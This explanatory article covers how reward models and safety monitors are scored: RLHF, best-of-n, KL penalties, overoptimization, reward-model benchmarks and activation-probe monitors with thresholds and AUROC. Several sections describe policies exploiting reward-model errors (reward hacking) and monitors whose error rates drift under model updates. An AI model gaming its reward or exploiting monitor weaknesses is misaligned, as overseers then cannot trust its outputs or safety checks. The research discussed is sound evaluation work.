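# Judging reward models and monitors by their downstream effect

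## Reward models, monitors and how they are scored

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an output a score meant to track human preference or quality. Developers use reward models to train language models and to pick the best of several answers. A monitor is a classifier that scores a system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while producing an output) for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Both are components of a larger system, which uses their scores.

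Researchers usually test a reward model or monitor on its own. They run it on a fixed set of labelled examples and compute a score, called a standalone metric, such as the share it gets right. But a reward model matters because of the language model it helps train, and a monitor matters because of what happens in the system it watches. The change that either one causes in that model or system is its downstream effect.

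### How a reward model learns from ranked pairs

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. In this last step, the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

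Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. Someone asked two models who the South African president was, and one answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

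Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer (A) a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer (B) a score of 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward and exp(z) is e raised to the power z. The scores differ by 1.5, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.22), or 0.82. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for this pair is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the Zuma answer, the penalty would have been −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores towards the opposite order. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 0.82, and a reward is meaningful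 only when compared with another.

A reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number.

### Best-of-n and policy-gradient training

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n makes it more likely that the pool contains a very good answer, but also that it contains a bad answer with an undeservedly high score.

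Policy-gradient training changes the policy. The algorithm samples answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy's parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more probable, then repeats this many times. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are algorithms of this family. They typically maximize

average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers compute it by sampling answers from the new policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that strays far from its starting point may receive more reward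 for answers that are no better.

A smaller λ makes the optimal policy favor high-reward answers more strongly. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The two answers above have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. If the starting policy gives each a probability of one half, the optimal policy gives the better-scored answer 82% of the time when λ = 1 and 95% of the time when λ = 0.5.

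KL divergence can also measure how far best-of-n effectively moves the policy, using the standard formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 16 answers gives about 1.8 nats and choosing among 1,000 gives about 5.9, so the distance grows slowly with n.

### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first careful measurements of what happens when language models are optimized hard against an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and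 PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, is the stage at which the true reward stalls or falls despite further gains in the proxy reward. In language models, it can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. Regret is the amount of true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead.

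Simple formulas fitted the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The formula was d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. In both, α describes the early gain and β the decay, and both constants may depend on the reward model's size and data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

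In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL value does not mean the same amount of optimization in the two methods. They also found that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

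Random error in the proxy explains part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise that raised their scores, and each extra point of proxy reward brings on average half a point of true reward. Noise of this kind makes the proxy too optimistic, but it can't make the true reward fall. The true reward can fall only if the errors behave differently in the region where optimization ends up. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to optimization concentrating on the outputs that the reward model overrates. A model that is accurate on average over its labelled pairs may still overrate some outputs badly.

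More preference data delays overoptimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They define overoptimization more narrowly, as the regime where higher proxy reward means strictly lower true reward.

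### Preference accuracy, on-policy and off-policy

The usual standalone metric for a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a reward model that scores the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5 gets the same credit as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Public benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025) grade reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and answers.

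*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of answer pairs, so a reward model's accuracy can differ from one distribution to another. On-policy accuracy uses answers sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy accuracy uses answers from other sources, typically other language models. During policy-gradient training, the reward model scores only on-policy answers to prompts in the training set. An off-policy benchmark may therefore mislead when its prompts or answers look very different from those used in training.

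On-policy accuracy is also hard to pin down because the policy keeps changing during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe how training moves the policy further from the texts the reward model was trained on, until the reward model has to extrapolate. Accuracy measured on the starting policy's answers is therefore a better guide to how the reward model performs early in training than later on.

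In mathematics and coding, a verifier often replaces the reward model. A verifier is a program or model that marks an answer correct or incorrect, and this mark is used as the reward, usually 1 or 0. A verifier can also be scored on its own, by how often its marks are right on a set of answers.

### Monitors, thresholds and the two error rates

A monitor usually outputs a score, and somebody has to decide which scores call for action. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind that uses activation probes, small models that compute a score from the internal activations of the language model they monitor. Probes need little extra compute because the language model already computes those activations. The score estimates the likelihood that a user's prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. If it exceeds a threshold, the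 system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing its answer. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

A monitor flags a case when its score exceeds a threshold, so it can miss a bad case or flag a harmless one. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so an operator who wants to catch more attacks generally has to accept more false alarms.

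For example, a monitor might give three bad prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. It flags every prompt whose score reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Bad cases flagged | True-positive rate | Harmless cases flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

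Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Medical researchers judge diagnostic tests in the same way, and *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* (Colak, Mutlu and colleagues, 2012) gives the counting rule. Each pair of one bad case and one harmless case gets 1 if the bad case scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average over all such pairs.

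| | Harmless, 0.7 | Harmless, 0.4 | Harmless, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The nine awards add up to 6.5, so the AUROC is 6.5/9, or 0.72. A monitor that scored at random would get about 0.5, and one that ranked every bad case above every harmless case would get 1.

Like preference accuracy, AUROC measures how many pairs are ordered correctly, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It also ignores a uniform shift in the scores, which matters for a monitor with a fixed threshold. If all six scores rise by 0.1, every pair keeps its order and the AUROC is still 0.72. But if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5, the monitor now flags all three bad cases and two of the three harmless ones, doubling the false-positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports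 a similar effect in practice. Ordinary updates to a language model changed the false-positive rate of a probe with a fixed threshold, while its AUROC changed little.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, such as those that exceed a false-alarm budget, the largest share of harmless cases that an operator is willing to flag. Kramár and colleagues picked their thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted most.

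### Downstream effect

A reward model's downstream effect is the true quality of the policy it produces, through best-of-n or training. To compare two reward models, an experimenter keeps the starting policy, prompts and algorithm the same, changes only the reward model, and measures the true reward of the two resulting policies. The same test works for verifiers. The true reward must come from a source other than the component being tested, such as human judges or a stronger reward model, as Gao and colleagues used.

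For a monitor, the downstream effect is the outcome with the monitor minus the outcome without it. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 flags 9 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. If the system refuses every flagged request, it gives 9 fewer harmful answers and turns away about 100 legitimate users. If it instead sends flagged requests to a human reviewer who makes no mistakes, it turns away no legitimate users but needs about 109 reviews. The same error rates therefore lead to different outcomes in the two systems. A task-aware metric tries to account for this by weighting a component's errors by their consequences for the system that uses it. Safety in robotics poses a similar difficulty. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a property of the whole system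 that improving one layer does not guarantee.

Standalone metrics are still worth using. They take much less compute than training a policy. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the reinforcement-learning runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, while scoring, sampling and reward-model training together took under 100. Standalone metrics are also repeatable, since anyone with the same component and dataset should get nearly the same number. Finally, they do not depend on one training run. Pan and colleagues note that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the choice of algorithm, the data selection and how the policy samples its answers, and that reported gains are hard to reproduce. A policy may therefore perform poorly because of the reward model or any of these other factors.

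One can also reasonably expect a standalone score to carry some information about the outcome. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss (the average penalty on held-back pairs) would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data, and found what they called weak evidence for this. Anyone who chooses between components by their standalone scores relies on a similar guess. When does a reward model that ranks more pairs correctly lead to a better policy, and when does a monitor with a higher AUROC lead to a better-protected system?

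## Ten reward models trained on corrupted labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. They merged eight public preference datasets into 112,400 labelled pairs and trained ten reward models on them, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. To vary the models' accuracy, they flipped the labels on a different share of the pairs for each model, making those labels favor the worse answer. The flips overlapped as much as possible, so a model with 5% of its labels flipped and one with 15% flipped saw different labels on only 10% of the pairs.

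Each of the ten models then served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. Unlike Gao and colleagues' gold model, the "true" reward here is no larger than its proxies, and it may itself have been trained on corrupted labels. A proxy's accuracy is the share of answer pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, that it ranks in the same order as the true reward does.

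Wen and colleagues again used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. They optimized it against each of the ten reward models, once by best-of-n with n = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. They used the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench both to measure the reward models' accuracy and to judge the resulting policies.

### Regret and the normalised drop ratio

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π. Wen and colleagues define regret by comparing π with the best and worst policies that lie within the same KL divergence of the starting policy:

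regret = (J(best) − J(π)) / (J(best) − J(worst))

A regret of 0 means that optimizing the proxy cost nothing, and a regret of 1 means that it produced the worst policy within reach. Nobody can compute this for a language model, because the best policy is unknown and the KL divergence is hard to control during training. The experiment therefore uses a substitute, the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (J(proxy-optimized policy) − J(starting policy)) / (J(truth-optimized policy) − J(starting policy))

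Both optimized policies come from the same algorithm with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy has a true reward of 0. If optimizing the true reward raises it to 4 and optimizing the proxy raises it to 3, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio means a better policy. A ratio of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the true reward, and a negative ratio means optimizing the proxy made the policy worse.

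### Is the link weak?

More accurate proxies generally led to better policies, and the link was closer for best-of-n than for PPO.

| Agreement between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (between ranks) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall correlation (between pairwise orderings) | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Pearson correlation (between raw values) | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

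Wen and colleagues call this a "weak positive correlation", which understates its strength. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.656 means that two randomly chosen cases are in the same order by accuracy and by outcome 83% of the time. The figure for PPO is 73%, compared with 50% by chance. The last row of the table shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate proxy. It is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the resulting policy, so it equals 1 if the pick is always the best. A random pick among nine proxies would average 0.31.

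The wide spread in accuracy among the reward models is a better reason for caution than the size of the coefficients. The experiment made the models deliberately unequal in quality, which makes any correlation with accuracy easier to see. Developers often choose between reward models that score within a few points of each other, and in this experiment policies turned out quite differently even within that range. In a further test, Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the label noise. The correlation for best-of-n was much lower than when they varied the size of the reward model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and they suggest this was because the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy.

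The coefficients are also too uncertain to justify the four decimal places in the original. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models and contain at most 45 different accuracies, because the two models in a pair agree with each other equally often. When Wen and colleagues later varied the KL penalty using the same reward models, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.484 instead of the earlier 0.610. It was 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.627 with 0.10. They argue that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and therefore more predictable. This may be right, but the two runs without a penalty differ by almost as much as the supposed effect. The mean reciprocal rank moved in the other direction, falling from 0.516 without a penalty to 0.375 at 0.10.

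So accuracy is fairly useful for ruling out bad reward models but unreliable for choosing among good ones, which is the use that "weak" describes.

### Which test pairs predict the outcome

When Wen and colleagues drew test sets from one model at a time, on-policy accuracy did not consistently predict the result better than accuracy on RewardBench's answers, which come from many models. With answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Spearman correlation was slightly higher for PPO (0.648 versus 0.610) but lower for best-of-n (0.644 versus 0.753). Answers from Vicuna-7B, an older model that had no part in the optimization, gave a higher best-of-n correlation than the Llama answers, at 0.703. The Llama answers come from the starting policy, so they are on-policy only at the start of PPO.

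The quality of the answers mattered more than their origin. Wen and colleagues ranked several answers to each prompt by true reward, then built test sets by pairing answers from chosen parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Their explanation is that PPO optimizes harder and pushes the policy toward high rewards, where the proxy's accuracy then matters most. This fits the PPO result well, but the best-of-n result is still rather puzzling, since the best of 1,280 answers also lies far above the average.

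How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the test prompts. Under best-of-n, the outcome on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.244 to 0.343 with accuracy on the other four categories (chat, hard chat, code and safety). A reward model with a high overall score can therefore be weak in the one subject a developer cares about. Under PPO, matching the category gave no such advantage, and the correlation for mathematics was only 0.145. The policy trains on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one category may affect its answers in another. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts or replace them with similar ones. As the share grew, the correlation for PPO fell steadily, while the correlation for best-of-n was less affected by rewording.

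In practical terms, Wen and colleagues mainly suggest collecting more answers per prompt. With five answers instead of two, each prompt yields ten pairs, and the correlation between accuracy and the outcome rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The best alternative statistic, a recent rank correlation called ξ, reached 0.677 and 0.688. These gains are small, about the size of the variation between repeated samples of the test answers. For best-of-n, accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs correlated more strongly with the outcome than any of the five-answer statistics did. When Wen and colleagues simulated error-prone annotators and held the number of comparisons fixed, extra answers helped best-of-n a little, with quickly diminishing returns, and did not significantly help PPO.

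Expected calibration error, a common statistic, almost completely failed to predict the outcome, with a correlation of 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. It groups answer pairs by the gap between their proxy scores, then compares the proxy's actual accuracy in each group with the confidence that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to a gap of that size. The weak correlation is unsurprising for best-of-n. Doubling all of a reward model's scores makes it look far more confident and can ruin its calibration, but the order of the answers doesn't change, so best-of-n returns the same ones.

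Accuracy also treats every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tests variants of accuracy that weight each misranking by the harm it does in policy-gradient training. These variants usually track the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. Nor does accuracy measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores for a single prompt. *RewardBench 2*, citing Razin and colleagues, lists this spread as a separate influence on training.

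### What accuracy would predict under normal noise

Wen and colleagues work out how close a link to expect in the simplest case, where the proxy differs from the true reward only by independent normal noise. If the true reward has variance σ_r² and the error has variance σ², a formula from Gao and colleagues implies that each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²) points of true reward. Wen and colleagues add an equation for accuracy in terms of the same two variances. It contains an integral that they consider too complex to solve analytically, so they plot a numerical solution. The integral has a closed form, which is not in their paper but follows from their equations in a few steps.

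Take two answers to the same prompt. The difference between their true rewards is normal with variance 2σ_r². The difference between their proxy rewards is that same quantity plus the difference between two errors, so its variance is 2(σ_r² + σ²). The correlation between the two differences is

ρ = σ_r / √(σ_r² + σ²)

The proxy ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, a classical result puts the probability of this at 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Setting that equal to the accuracy and solving for ρ gives

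ρ = cos(π(1 − accuracy))

The fraction of the proxy gain that is real is σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²), which equals ρ², or cos²(π(1 − accuracy)). For a reward model with 75% accuracy, the angle π(1 − accuracy) is 45 degrees, and half of the proxy gain is real. At 90% accuracy, the angle is 18 degrees and the fraction is about nine tenths.

The normalised drop ratio instead divides the true gain by the gain that optimizing the true reward would have achieved. Best-of-n returns an answer whose proxy score is, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on n. The expected true reward of that answer is m × ρ × σ_r above the mean. Selecting by true reward would have given a gain of m × σ_r, so the predicted ratio is ρ. Reinforcement learning gives the same ratio if both policies are optimal for their rewards and end at the same KL divergence.

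| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real (ρ²) | Predicted NDR (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Under this model, accuracy completely determines the outcome, so the rank correlation between the two would be 1 apart from measurement error. Gains in accuracy also have diminishing returns. Going from 60% to 75% adds 0.40 to the ratio, while going from 90% to 95% adds only 0.04. A developer relying on this model would stop improving a reward model at about 90% accuracy.

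### Where the outcomes leave the curve

The measured correlations are well below 1, and when Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of the proxy gain under best-of-n that was real, some reward models lay far from the predicted curve. They then tracked the true reward as n grew. When the model trained on clean labels served as the true reward, the true reward hardly declined for any proxy. When they instead used the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the true reward eventually fell under nearly all the proxies, which independent normal noise cannot cause. Some of these proxies had accuracies similar to those in the first case.

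Gao and colleagues found the same discrepancy and discussed it using a taxonomy of the ways a measure fails once someone optimizes it (Goodhart's law). Independent noise is the "regressional" kind. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the "extremal" kind, in which optimization produces outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and keep doing so well after extra length stops helping.

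One example shows a reward model going wrong on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100 samples, it scored a rambling sentence about tornadoes highest (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). With 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

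The size of rare errors also matters, though such errors barely affect accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for one answer in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so accuracy is at least 99.8%, and the normal-noise formula predicts a ratio of almost exactly 1. But a sample of 1,280 answers has a 72% chance of containing at least one of them, and best-of-n then returns it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows how the size of errors matters more generally in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the error is independent of the true reward and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, optimization can still bring large true gains. If it is heavy-tailed, the paper proves that some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward. The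 normal-noise formula doesn't cover this second case, because the normal distribution is light-tailed.

These results conflict less than they appear to with Gao and colleagues' guess that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, because the two studies were designed differently. Gao and colleagues used a single gold model, tested their proxies on pairs of the policy's own answers, and averaged most of their data points over several training runs, which smooths out differences between individual reward models. Wen and colleagues changed the true reward ten times and reported each combination separately. Neither study can show how well the pattern carries over to human judgement. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another in ways that people do not, and this concern is stronger for ten copies of Llama trained on nearly the same data.

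### Why low error cannot guarantee low regret

Theory had already given reasons to expect exceptions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret. The proof starts with the correct reward and a bad policy whose outputs rarely appear in the data, then raises the reward on only those outputs until the bad policy is the best one under the learned reward. The average error stays small because it weights each mistake by how often the data contain it, whereas an optimizer favors the outputs with the highest reward, even if they are rare in the data.

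For example, suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1 and an answer worth 0 makes up one in 1,000 of the test answers. A learned reward that scores this answer 2 and every other answer correctly has an average error of 0.002. The policy that maximizes this learned reward always gives the worthless answer, so its regret is 1.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a small enough average error ε guarantees low regret if the data give every possible output some minimum probability p, because the error on any one output is then at most ε/p. But language models have so many possible answers that p is close to zero, which makes the required accuracy unattainable. They also show that similar problems persist when training penalizes distance from the starting policy.

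Another approach measures the distance between whole reward functions instead of accuracy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such distance, called EPIC. It first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as a bonus for entering a state that is offset by a penalty for leaving it. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). For single answers to a prompt under the normal-noise model, this equals sin(π(1 − accuracy)/2), so in that case the distance contains the same information as accuracy.

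EPIC's advantage is a proven limit on regret, proportional to the distance multiplied by a number K. K must be large enough that the optimized policies never encounter any situation more than K times as often as it appears in the test data. In the example of the worthless answer, the policy always gives an answer that appears once in 1,000 cases in the data, so K is at least 1,000 and the limit is almost uninformative. EPIC still has the weakness that Fluri and colleagues exploit, but the weakness is visible in the formula.

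Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's limit depends on the size of the reward numbers instead of on how much reward a policy could gain or lose. Their own family of distances in effect measures the angle between two reward functions, after removing all differences that don't change the ordering of policies. A small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees that some optimization step would go badly wrong. In 49,152 comparisons between random rewards in small simulated environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the STARC versions highlighted in the paper had 0.856 and 0.873. These figures are only roughly comparable with Wen and colleagues' 0.753, since the tasks and the correlation measures differ. Still, EPIC needed full access to the true reward in environments with 32 states to reach 0.778, so "weak"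 seems an even harsher description of 0.753.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also shows how to use an upper limit on the angle to stop optimizing before the true reward can start to fall, although stopping that early may give up some achievable true reward. But the angle is hard to measure outside small environments. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task, two rewards with a true distance of 0 came out about 0.9 apart, though the estimates put the rewards they tested in the expected order.

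Gleave and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the construction in Fluri and colleagues' proof. An agent in a maze had to go around a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except near a spot far from the goal, where it was higher than at the goal. Mirage had an EPIC distance of 0.017 from the true reward when measured on the movements of a randomly acting agent, which rarely reached that spot. A reward model learned from labelled examples had about twice that distance, 0.036. Yet the policy trained on the learned reward scored −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward, while the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Mirage's distance was even smaller, 0.00005, when measured on data from an expert that went straight to the goal. The distance rose to 0.397, making the problem visible, only when Gleave and colleagues mixed random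 and expert behavior so that the test data covered both sides of the wall.

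## Reward-model benchmarks checked against trained models

The corrupted-label experiment used ten closely related reward models, but a public benchmark has to compare reward models from many developers, and the policies trained on them have to please real users or pass real tests. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, appeared in 2024, and its developers called for more research on how its scores relate to success in training. The developers of several later benchmarks did some of that research by training policies and comparing the results with the benchmark scores.

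### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and pick the better one. The other part contains 2,555 prompts from tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt in this part has 32 answers from the same language model, and a program can mark each answer right or wrong.

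They computed twelve metrics. The simplest is accuracy on the human votes. Others compare whole language models. The votes involve 20 models, so a reward model's choices imply a ranking of them, which can be correlated with the ranking from the human votes. On the right-or-wrong answers, the metrics include accuracy, AUROC and the quality of the answer that best-of-n selects as n rises to 32.

To find out which metrics mattered, Frick and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine popular reward models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on fixed pairs of answers to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The base model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer. The rejected answer came from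 a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. The nine training sets therefore differed only because the reward models ranked the answers differently. The trained policies then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick and colleagues' summary of their work, lists the reward models' results on hard prompts. Those results appear here next to each trained policy's Arena score, which has a margin of error of about 10 points.

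| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Correlation with human ranking of 20 models | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
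| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained base model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no detectable improvement, including the largest.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked whole language models predicted almost nothing about that score. Skywork-Gemma-27B, for example, ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as people did, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on single pairs, and its policy ended up slightly below the base model. A ranking averages over many answers, so individual mistakes cancel out, but in training each mistake puts the wrong answer into the data. Frick and colleagues give a similar explanation, that accuracy is the more fine-grained measure.

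They also found that a reward model's weak domains may matter more than its average. They rescaled the scores in six categories of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, and summarized each reward model by a low quantile of its scores instead of the mean. The correlation for accuracy then peaked at 0.80, and nearly every other metric improved. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. This is plausible for reinforcement learning but fits DPO less well, because the policy doesn't search for new answers that the reward model overrates. The only search happens before training, when the best of 16 answers is chosen.

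The original RewardBench did much worse than accuracy on the votes, and its scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores across these nine reward models. But the comparison is unfair to RewardBench, because Frick and colleagues chose the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores. This left little variation in RewardBench scores to correlate with the Arena scores, while accuracy on the new votes was free to vary.

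With only nine policies, the correlation of 0.77 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.2 to 0.95. It was the best result among 74 combinations of metric and domain, so it will look good partly by luck. On hard prompts, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Four of the benchmark's developers had worked on Athene.

Human voters also reward style. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers longer answers. It was 59.8% accurate on hard prompts, more than three of the nine reward models, but did worse than chance on the right-or-wrong answers. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on the human votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while the metrics based on correct answers predicted them as well as before.

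The results apply to one base model and to DPO. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need something different from a reward model.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-n

*RewardBench 2* tested best-of-n and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already seen them. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest. Guessing is therefore right 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

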